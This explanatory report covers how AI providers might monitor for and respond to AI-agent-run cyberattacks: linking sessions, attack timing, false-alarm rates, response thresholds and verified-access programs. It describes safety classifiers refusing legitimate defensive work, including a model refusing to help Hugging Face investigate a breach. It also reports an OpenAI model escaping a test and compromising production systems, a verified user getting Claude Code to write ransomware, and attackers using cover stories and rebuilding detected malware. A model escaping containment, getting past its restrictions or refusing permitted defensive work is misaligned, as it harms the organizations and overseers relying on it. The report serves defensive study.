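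Sharing more information would help most with attackers someone has already caught. If one company bans a group and passes on the addresses of its servers, other companies can search their own records for those addresses. Anthropic already shares intelligence with industry partners and the authorities where it considers this appropriate. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, stole keys for several providers' models from a single AI vendor, so a warning from any one of those providers could have alerted the others.

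Sharing of this kind does little to expose a campaign that nobody has recognized yet, because a company that has seen only one or two harmless-looking parts has nothing to report. To find the campaign, the companies would have to compare ordinary users' sessions, or data derived from them, before they had any reason to suspect those users. No agreement would let them see what an attacker does with a model running on his own machine.

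### The privacy of linking sessions

Brown and colleagues' monitor has to keep texts from past sessions, whereas a monitor without a memory can discard each conversation after scoring it. Their monitor also shows a single language model excerpts from several customers' work. Those excerpts could include unpublished code, passwords or the layout of a company's network, which would make the memory worth stealing.

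Linking sessions also lets a decision about one user depend on what strangers have done. Suppose an administrator asks her agent to list the accounts on a server, and the monitor groups her request with an attack on the same type of server. It might then refuse a request it would have allowed the day before. She would have trouble appealing, because the provider couldn't fully explain the refusal without revealing something about other customers.

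The provider can store less text. In Brown and colleagues' design, only the few most suspicious texts in a cluster count toward its total or reach the language model. New sessions can push a text out of that group but can't bring it back in, so as long as nothing expires, the provider could delete the rest without changing the result. The monitor would still have to process everyone's sessions.

Isak and Dressman's list takes up even less space, since it needs only a 1 or a 0 for each component. But a permanent record that someone has obtained two thirds of a phishing kit is sensitive too, especially if they had a good reason to obtain it. Deleting such records after a month would protect that person, but it would also let a slow enough attacker go unnoticed.

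## Do attacks run by AI agents still leave time between the early stages and the harm?

An early alarm is useful only if some time passes between the early stages of an attack and the damage. The kill chain model suggests such a gap, because it puts reconnaissance first and theft last. Critics have long complained that the model is too linear, since real intruders skip stages, return to earlier ones and work on several at once.

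Supporters of the model usually reply that it is for organizing defenses, not for predicting the order of an attack. Hutchins and colleagues used the seven stages as the rows of a table in which defenders list their ways to detect or stop an intruder at each stage. An empty row reveals a gap in the defenses, whatever order the attacker works in. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) uses stages in much the same way for attacks that hijack an AI system. It places reconnaissance after initial access, and neither of the two demonstrations it describes included any reconnaissance. The paper still treats the stages as useful, and advises defenders to assume that the attacker will get in and to break the chain at a later step.

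That reply works for planning defenses, but a provider that uses the stage of an attack to judge how much time is left relies on the stages happening in order. Rees warns in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* that attackers may "run discovery five times", so seeing a scan doesn't mean the theft is still days away.

### How long the attacks take

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes several attack timings. Three involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Another involves GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that stole several providers' keys from an AI vendor. The table adds a case from Google's research, described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

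| Attackers | What they did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud environment | About 3 hours |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Went from first access to bulk data theft at a business software company | Hours |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 companies | About 34 hours |
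| Google's case | Planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials after compromising a cloud system | Under 6 hours |
| GTG-50020 | Attacked roughly 30 AI companies | About 4 days |

(An access token is a string of characters that lets software log in without a password. It has nothing to do with the tokens that a language model reads.)

The three-hour count starts after the attackers already had the stolen token, so it leaves out their preparation, which probably took much longer. One French-speaking operator in the ShinyHunters cases ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords the developers had left inside. According to Anthropic, this system and a similar one supplied the credentials for most of the operator's confirmed breaches. So the early stage was long, but it wasn't aimed at any particular victim. Much of it ran as ordinary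 software on rented servers, so an AI provider might see the program being written and nothing afterward.

Anthropic doesn't give a typical time for an AI-run breach or compare AI-run breaches with similar ones carried out by hand, so these figures show only how fast an attack can be. Some attacks are much slower, such as the Mexican campaign, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026 according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that some Chinese hackers run their AI attacks "low and slow" to avoid detection, although most AI threats are still noisy. A slow attack gives the provider more time to respond but leaves less evidence in any one week.

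The time available also depends on the victim. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The theft was the last stage of the attack on the provider, but it came near the beginning of the attacks on its customers. GTG-50020 found one method that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against all 30 companies. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a new one began about every three hours. An alarm at the end of the first attack would still have been early for the other 29 companies, though too late for the first.

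### Parallel work and loops

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organizations, was working on several stages of attack at once. Anthropic describes five parallel lines of work: break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments' networks, a search for unknown flaws in security products, malware development, and infrastructure for collecting intelligence. In each larger task, a lead agent divided the work among subagents. Some of the work continued while the operators were away.

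The reconnaissance had no natural end either, since each round's findings added targets for the next. In one month, a single workflow searching for flaws found more than a dozen possible ones. Meanwhile, another workflow was trying to break into government organizations that used the same kinds of equipment.

A provider would therefore have to track the stage separately for each target. For some of GTG-10007's targets, there does seem to have been time. Anthropic writes that the group did reconnaissance in many countries but concentrated its hands-on intrusion work on victims in China. Attacks on many of the foreign organizations may never have got past reconnaissance before Anthropic banned the accounts. At least one did, and the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

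Agents run by GTG-20006, the group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, repeatedly checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and started rebuilding it as soon as they found that one had. The people involved mainly adjusted the written instructions for these workflows. Anthropic argues that, at least in theory, attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders can deploy them.

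If so, detecting malware on the victim's computer delays the attack less than it used to. But the AI provider may be in a better position than the victim, because each rebuild goes through its model. Someone who asks for malware might be a researcher with a laboratory, but it is much harder to explain why someone's agents would rebuild it because a security product has just caught it on a stranger's machine, though a red team with a client's permission might do the same.

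A monitor that multiplies likelihood ratios gets the same product whatever order the evidence arrives in. Attacks that loop back to earlier stages or run several stages at once therefore cause it less trouble than they cause a monitor that waits to see reconnaissance, then exploitation, then theft.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous thing about an AI-run attack is how the agent orchestrates the steps, which a list of techniques doesn't show. Their main example is GTG-1002, which used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, but GTG-1002 had the top risk score. They attribute the difference to orchestration by an agent that chained the steps together, decided what to do next and carried it out with little human help.

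The basic point is sound. Suppose one user asks for code for 30 attack techniques over several months, and another has an agent use the same 30 techniques against one company in an afternoon. Both users would have the same list of techniques, but only the second case involves an intruder in a company's network.

However, the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a top ARiES score requires full marks for threat and impact. A state-backed group with clear malicious intent and confirmed victims would have scored highly on both even if people had typed every command. It isn't possible to tell from one campaign how much of its score came from the orchestration.

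Anthropic's later report says that autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but that several of the most serious compromises came from operations that a human directed at every step.

Chaining steps together does not by itself distinguish an attacker from other users. Agents are built to carry out a series of steps without constant supervision, as an administrator's agent does during a migration. Even software made for chaining attacks has legitimate uses. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using ARTEX and similar automated penetration-testing frameworks, and Anthropic found two groups using public frameworks of this kind. A professional tester could run the same software against a client's systems. Chaining is therefore better evidence of how much damage a session could do, and how quickly, than of whether the session is an attack. A provider needs to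 estimate both the possible damage and the likelihood of an attack to decide how urgently to respond.

### What MITRE has added

According to Guru and colleagues, ATT&CK had no entries in June 2026 for an AI autonomously orchestrating a kill chain, deciding to change direction during an attack, or directing execution without human intervention. They want new categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

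There is also an argument for leaving the ATT&CK catalog as it is, because it classifies what an attacker does. A scan of a victim's network is the same technique whether a person or an agent runs it. Anthropic's September cases give this view some support, since they involved stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and none depended on an entirely new technique.

Version 20, released in October, was the first major release after the study, and MITRE says it adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees marks Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion as new. Prompt injection means feeding malicious instructions to an AI system, so it covers attacks on an agent more than attacks by one. The catalog also has Query Public AI Services under Reconnaissance and Generate Content under Resource Development, which are closer to what GTG-1002 did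 but describe individual tasks. None of these entries covers an agent that links the tasks together. There are still 15 tactics, and MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention a category for orchestration.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogs attacks on AI systems, so it doesn't fill the gap. In ATLAS, for example, Initial Access means gaining access to the AI system. The security company Zenity helped MITRE add 14 techniques and sub-techniques concerning agents, but these also describe what attackers do to agents. GTG-1002 deceived Claude with a cover story, but the group's targets were other organizations' networks.

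MITRE's way of analyzing individual incidents may be a better model. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how researchers mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to ATLAS, then diagrammed the flow of each attack to find the techniques that attackers relied on most. A provider could diagram a session in a similar way, using the same technique names but also showing the orchestration, including which step's output the agent used for the next one and where a person intervened.

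A provider doesn't have to wait for MITRE. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing its own signals for multistep autonomous execution. But companies that use different definitions will have trouble comparing results or warning each other about the same behavior.

### Plans in writing

Automation may also make attackers easier to recognize, because an intruder who leaves agents to work overnight has to write down at least part of the plan, which he could keep in his head if he typed each command himself. According to Anthropic, people still chose the targets in the September cases, so somebody had to tell the agents which ones.

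If an agent loads a file of targets or instructions at the start of a session, the provider can read it before the agent uses any attack technique. GTG-10007 saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions. GTG-50020 kept a scope file for each target, which started a workflow that assigned reconnaissance and exploitation to parallel agents. CyberInsider reports that the attacker in Google's six-hour case combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and predefined agent instructions.

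This could make a large difference to the timing. In the six-step database example, a monitor that flagged 1% of harmless sessions needed likelihood ratios that multiplied to 90, and it raised the alarm only at step 6, as the agent copied the data out. Suppose the session had opened with a list of 50 unrelated organizations and an instruction to collect passwords from each. If attackers were 100 times as likely as administrators to begin a session that way, the monitor would have raised the alarm before step 1. (The figure of 100 is invented, but the instruction is far more revealing than a network scan.)

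Some scope files would reveal less, because professional testers also use them to list the systems a client has agreed to have tested. Each of GTG-50020's files covered one target, so a single file might have looked much like a tester's. An attacker can also add a false claim of permission. A target list that mixes ministries, retailers and hospitals is harder to explain, but a research group that surveys the internet might have one.

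Instruction files are more useful to providers when attackers reuse them. In the influence operations that Anthropic investigated, the actors reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. If hackers do this as well, a provider that finds the instructions in one banned account can search for them in others. These files could plausibly help providers detect attacks, but the benefit is unmeasured, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the hacking groups' files stated a malicious purpose or whether any of them led to an alarm.

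### Automatic blocking and human review

A monitor that scores a tool call before the call runs can stop it almost immediately. Guru and colleagues report that the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models block individual requests for prohibited activity. Human review takes longer, and Anthropic hasn't published how long its staff need to assess a flagged account. Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days, although the company banned accounts during that time.

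The table shows how late an alarm could come and still leave time to interrupt each attack. The review times of one hour and 16 hours are assumptions, with 16 hours representing a case that waits until the next morning.

| Response | Three-hour cloud takeover | 34-hour theft of tokens | 30-day campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | Just before the end | Just before the end | Just before the end |
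| Human review, 1 hour | 2 hours in | 33 hours in | Last day |
| Human review, 16 hours | Too slow | 18 hours in | Day 29 |
| Ten-day investigation | Too slow | Too slow | Day 20 |

These deadlines overstate the time available to respond, because an alarm 33 hours into the theft would save only the last few tokens. Even with these deadlines, a defender who waits until morning cannot prevent a three-hour takeover.

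A one-hour review might be fast enough, but only if the monitor is sensitive enough to flag the attack early. If the six steps of the database example took half an hour each, a monitor that flagged 10% of harmless sessions would flag the attack at the start of step 4, leaving an hour and a half before the theft was complete. One that flagged 1% would do so at the start of step 6, leaving half an hour. The second monitor would flag far fewer harmless sessions, but a one-hour review would end after the data had been stolen.

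Automatic blocking avoids the delay, but ambiguous steps, such as listing a company's servers, provide too little evidence to justify it. Blocking works better when the provider has decided in advance that an activity is too risky to allow without verification. For example, going from one stolen token to full control of a cloud environment normally involves gaining higher permissions, which Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 were meant to block by default. The monitor doesn't have to work out who the user is to apply such a block.

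There is a little evidence that stronger safeguards on the most capable models help. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the hacking cases it describes used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. But Fable 5 came out only in June, attackers may have preferred other models for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it found. The attackers behind the three-hour takeover also didn't use the most capable models, so stronger safeguards on those models alone wouldn't have stopped them.

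Slower responses are more useful when the harm takes time. A network of fake news sites needs readers before it can mislead anyone, and Anthropic says it disrupted several influence operations before they could build an audience. A hacking campaign can also last much longer than any single break-in. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. A review that finished the next morning would have come too late for a company breached in the first few hours, but cutting off the key that day could have protected many of the later targets, unless the attackers had another key ready.

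## How many false alarms does earlier detection cost, and what responses do they justify?

Suppose an AI provider handles one million sessions, of which 100 belong to attacks. The real base rate could be much higher or lower. The table applies this assumed rate to two settings of the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built to catch attacks spread over several accounts.

| Monitor setting | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
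|---|---|---|---|
| 85.0% recall, 4.30% false positives | 85 | About 43,000 | 1 in 507 |
| 65.8% recall, 1.47% false positives | 66 | About 14,700 | 1 in 224 |

Even at the stricter setting, more than 99% of the alarms are false. The more sensitive setting catches 19 more attacks but raises about 28,300 more false alarms, or nearly 1,500 for each additional attack.

These figures simplify what the researchers measured. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, but they counted false alarms by conversation. If each campaign spanned five sessions, the 100 attack sessions would make up 20 campaigns, and the sensitive setting would catch 17 of them with the same number of false alarms as before. Attacks were also about 100 times more common in their test than here, so both rows are probably optimistic.

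Raising the alarm earlier in a session also produces more false alarms. In the six-step database example, moving the alarm from step 6 to step 4 meant flagging 10% of harmless sessions instead of 1%. Across a million sessions of ordinary server work, that would add about 90,000 false alarms.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for conventional security software. He imagined a small office network with two intrusions a day among a million log entries. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct, software that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one event in 100,000. At one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The share of intrusions caught mattered much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the one-in-100,000 rate reduced the share of correct alarms only from 66%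 to 58%.

The monitor in the table falls far short of Axelsson's standard. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct at 85% recall, it could raise only about 43 false alarms, a thousandth as many as it does.

Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the people who answer them. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. A reviewer who sees 500 honest users for every attacker may well dismiss the alarm about the attacker too.

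### Costs and thresholds

The best setting depends on what the provider does with an alarm. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that an undetected attack does $100,000 of damage, a review costs $30 in staff time, and blocking an honest user costs her $100 in lost work. If a person reviews every alarm, the sensitive setting costs about $44,000 for each additional attack it catches, which is less than the damage. If every alarm blocks the user automatically, that cost rises to about $147,000, which is more than the damage, so the less sensitive setting is better. A provider that expected an attack to do $1 million of damage would choose the sensitive setting either way.

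Staff time may run out before money does. Reviewing 43,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take four people a full year. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its own models. A 4.3% false-positive rate on that many transcripts would produce about 20 million false alarms, which would take roughly 1,900 people a full year to review. At that scale, a stronger model has to clear most of the alarms before a person sees any.

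The same reasoning shows how much evidence each kind of response needs. A response is better than doing nothing if:

odds of an attack > c / (s × M)

A response is worthwhile once the odds of an attack reach c to sM, where M is the damage the attack would do, s is the share of that damage the response prevents, and c is what the response costs when the user is honest. For example, if refusing an honest user costs $100 and refusing an attacker prevents 60% of $100,000 in damage, refusal is worthwhile once the odds reach 100 to 60,000, or 1 to 600. If the odds were 1 to 10,000 at the start of the session, the evidence has to multiply them by about 17.

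The table does this for four responses, using the likelihood ratios from the six-step example. The costs and percentages are illustrative.

| Response | Cost if the user is honest | Damage prevented | Ratio needed | When the session reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about authorization | $1 | 5% | 2 | Step 2, looking up known flaws |
| Human review | $30 | 80% | 3.75 | Step 3, listing user accounts |
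| Refusal | $100 | 60% | 17 | Step 4, gathering passwords |
| Account ban | $5,000 | 90% | 556 | Only after the request to erase the logs |

Asking a question at step 2 is worthwhile even though it stops few attackers, because it barely inconveniences an honest user. A ban that cuts off a company's account could cost thousands of dollars, so justifying it takes nearly 300 times as much evidence. The ban also comes after the thief has the data, so the 90% figure overstates how much it helps this victim, though it could still protect the next one.

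A provider can therefore respond mildly to weak evidence and more severely as the evidence grows, rather than picking one threshold. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related argument about conventional systems. Acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them.

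### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepts many false alarms. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. What Anthropic calls the safety margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category, where reconnaissance mostly falls.

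For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. The company expected the additional blocks to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Anthropic thought a missed attack with this model could do more damage, which under the formula justifies acting on weaker evidence. It also reduced the harm of a mistaken block by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling users about the switch.

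The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

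Anthropic itself says the additional blocks prevented little harm. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. So the width of the margin depends on the consequences for the provider as well as on what attackers could do and what users lose. A miss that alarms a government can do the provider serious harm even if it helps no attacker.

In Anthropic's early figures, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 on average. That is close to the 4.3% in the example, but it includes correct blocks as well as mistakes and isn't limited to cybersecurity.

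An average also hides how much more often some users are blocked than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports independent tests of Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The questions weren't about hacking, but security staff could similarly be blocked throughout the day, even if most customers hardly noticed the classifier.

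Published block rates also go out of date quickly. seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested harmless academic questions, cautions that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Anthropic has since done this with its biology safeguards, which now block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. In cybersecurity, blocks reportedly fell by roughly 60% with Fable 5.1 and by roughly 60% again with Fable 5.2, which together would leave a user with about a sixth of the original blocks. If the safeguards are still as robust, much of the extra blocking at launch added very little safety.

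### Complaints from defenders

The complaints began when Fable 5 came out. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security veteran Matt Suiche said that the model treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and downgraded him. Anthropic lists writing secure code as a benign use. According to CyberScoop, a letter from security researchers said that IT and security workers couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks, and that this became a joke in the field on launch day.

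Suiche thought the classifier was reacting to keywords. He may be right about Fable 5, but Campbell and colleagues found that older models' refusals depended on more than keywords.

The blocks began before Fable. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a red teamer's account of using Claude Code in April. He asked it to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as a violation of its usage policy.

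False alarms continued with the later versions. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own project. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which showed that the flaw was real, helped him fix it, and checked the result. He also objected to Anthropic's verification program because he would have to show identification, wait days for an answer, and give up any exemption from data retention.

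A wrongful block does the most harm during an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how, in July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group Talos, points out that Hugging Face could switch because its business is working with such models. He advises other companies to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready.

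These accounts show the harm a block can do, but we can't use them to estimate how common wrongful blocks are, because people rarely blog about requests that went through. The accounts do support a more general objection from Bianco, techtipsy and others that attackers can use open-weight models that don't refuse, so the safeguards mainly slow down defenders.

That objection has some force. If most attackers could easily switch, a refusal might prevent only 10% of the damage instead of 60%. Refusing would then require a ratio of 100 rather than 17, which the session in the six-step example wouldn't reach until step 6. But many attackers, including skilled state-backed groups, were still using Claude in 2026, so they evidently saw some advantage in it.

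Anthropic partly accepts the objection in its policy. It aimed to stop Fable 5 from doing "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable find and fix it. By that logic, the company should block less vulnerability finding as open-weight models improve.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, founder Katie Moussouris objects to the margin itself. She argues that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense, so a classifier that interrupts it leaves flaws unfixed. She would remove only the safeguards most likely to get in defenders' way. The formula omits this harm unless c includes the damage from a flaw that stays open because the agent stopped halfway through the repair.

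### From a silent record to a warning

The mildest response is to record the alarm and do nothing else. This doesn't delay the user, and if the same account later does something more suspicious, the monitor can start with a higher estimate of the probability of an attack. But a record alone doesn't prevent damage, and it reduces the user's privacy somewhat.

Asking about authorization interrupts the user for a few seconds. Most attackers will have an answer ready, but the monitor can check it against what the agent finds. The models in Campbell and colleagues' study refused more often when students mentioned their authorization, so a provider that asks for an explanation has to be careful not to treat an honest answer as a sign of guilt.

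Switching to a less capable model lets the user keep working, though how much performance she loses depends on the task. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself in a test called Agents' Last Exam, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The difference is only a rough guide to the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

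Switching a user to an older model works best when the danger comes from the newer model's skill, such as finding a flaw that only experts could find. It does little to stop a network scan, which an older model can run just as well. Moving a suspicious user from Fable to Opus would also still give them the kind of model that the attackers in Anthropic's September report were already using.

Telling users about the switch matters too. Fortune (2026) reports a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release, after readers of its system card found that the model would give worse answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling users. Anthropic soon made the fallback visible. Hiding the switch would deny attackers useful feedback, but it would also give an administrator repairing a server worse advice without her knowledge.

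A refusal immediately stops the requested step, but the attacker also learns that he has been noticed and can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. A refusal is therefore more useful if the monitor records it and tracks what he does next.

Human review is slower but doesn't interrupt honest users. A reviewer can read the whole session, compare it with others from the account, and look up who owns the target. Review therefore comes before refusal in the table, although it costs the provider more than asking the user a question.

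A ban closes the account, but the attacker still has his plans and may have another account. If he was using a stolen key, replacing the key would stop him just as well as a ban and disrupt its owner much less.

Warning the victim, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case, is the only response that can help after the attacker has left the provider's service. A mistaken warning might send a security team on a needless emergency search and could reveal what a customer was working on. But the organization can usually find out whether it ordered a test, which the provider can't see. Discreetly asking the organization's security contact might therefore be justified earlier than a ban, at least when the session clearly identifies the target and the suspected harm is serious.

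### Anthropic's verification program

A provider can also vet some users before any alarm. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes cyber safeguards for people whose identity and work the company has checked. Since October 2026, it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
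| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

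Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organizations provide their registration details. Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show evidence of its work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without formal accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

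Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is malicious. Approved users may also have permitted work blocked by mistake. The Ukrainian report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, July 2026) describes complaints from verified researchers that they got a full answer one day and a refusal to the same request the next.

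The program leaves out several groups of legitimate users. People on the free plan can't apply. A penetration tester who works alone can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. Firms that test clients' systems need separate approval for that work, even after Anthropic has accepted them into a tier. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds that the company may turn down organizations it can't verify, considers the legal environment where an applicant operates, and is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

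In July, Moussouris predicted that most organizations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. The new tiers make that less likely, since even individuals can now apply. But Defense Access is for people who regularly do security work, so the administrator moving a database may still not qualify.

### OpenAI's program

OpenAI runs a similar program. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April 2026 that the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

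OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access in June. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with more precise safeguards for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more specialized model, for authorized red teaming and penetration testing. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Access, with tiers named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

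In June, individuals and organizations could apply to OpenAI for access. OpenAI considered their identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much they could contribute to security more widely. Buying a contract didn't guarantee access to the specialized model. Approved users could test other people's systems only with explicit permission, and they couldn't resell the access or build it into a product for customers. They still encountered some refusals. When a company applies, its attestations become part of the contract.

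### How a verified account could be abused

Verification is meant to lower the probability of an attack that a monitor assigns to an account, but this also makes verified accounts valuable to attackers. If verified accounts are a hundred times less likely than others to be used for an attack, the starting odds are 1 to 1,000,000. After all six steps of the database example, the probability of an attack would still be only 0.024%, which is lower than for an unverified user after two steps.

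An attacker could steal a verified account, buy access from an employee, or set up a company that passes the checks. A genuine tester could also attack somebody who never hired him. At least at first, each would look like the work the provider had approved.

The red teamer who wrote about his blocked request in April tried a simpler test. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work within a few days but warned him that ransomware was still prohibited. Claude Code then wrote ransomware for him. He concluded that the limit was more of a suggestion than a security control. He tested Opus 4.7 under the old program, which had a single level of access, so his result doesn't show how well the new tiers work.

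He compares verification to the rules that require banks to know their customers. A bank checks a customer's identity, works out what normal activity should look like for that customer, and watches riskier accounts more closely. The comparison is useful because the identity check is only the first step. If a company is verified for malware analysis and then starts scanning hospitals, the provider should notice the change more easily because it knows what the company said it would do.

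Anthropic's security requirements mainly target theft. All tiers require multi-factor authentication. Defense Access currently allows API keys only if they expire within seven days, and it will stop allowing API keys altogether on December 15, 2026. A seven-day limit would have cut off the ShinyHunters affiliates who used one stolen key for about three weeks. Red Team Access adds background checks and organization-controlled devices, which also make insider misuse harder. But applicants attest to these controls themselves, so the protection depends partly on their honesty and competence.

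### Data retention and appeals

Anthropic requires program members to allow data retention so it can look for misuse. By default, people also review automated flags, and they can't assess a session that the company has already deleted. Organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. In June, customers who wanted zero data retention in OpenAI's program had to arrange it separately.

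Some security researchers have good reason to object to retention. Details of an unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to InternetUA, and a leak would let criminals exploit it before anyone had a fix. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the vulnerability company Crowdfense, said his colleagues search for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves their control. A provider that insists on retention will probably lose some of its most careful users and any chance of distinguishing their work from an attacker's.

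Applicants have few ways to contest a decision. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI has been stricter. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on its community forum, a support representative told an applicant that applicants could not retry verification or appeal the result. The representative couldn't override or explain the result.

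Another user describes a different problem in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*. OpenAI had approved him, then removed his access in July because his paid plan had lapsed. When he tried to get it back, he couldn't complete the verification. He was told by email to contact support about errors, but support said it couldn't change the result. These are two complaints from a forum, so they don't show how often verification goes wrong.

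Appeals are important because the base rate of attacks is so low. A provider that suspended every session flagged at the sensitive setting in the first table would suspend about 500 honest users for every attacker. An appeal could also provide evidence that the monitor lacked. The administrator could prove that she controls her company's website, or a tester could name a client for the provider to call. An attacker could appeal too, but he would have to produce the same proof.
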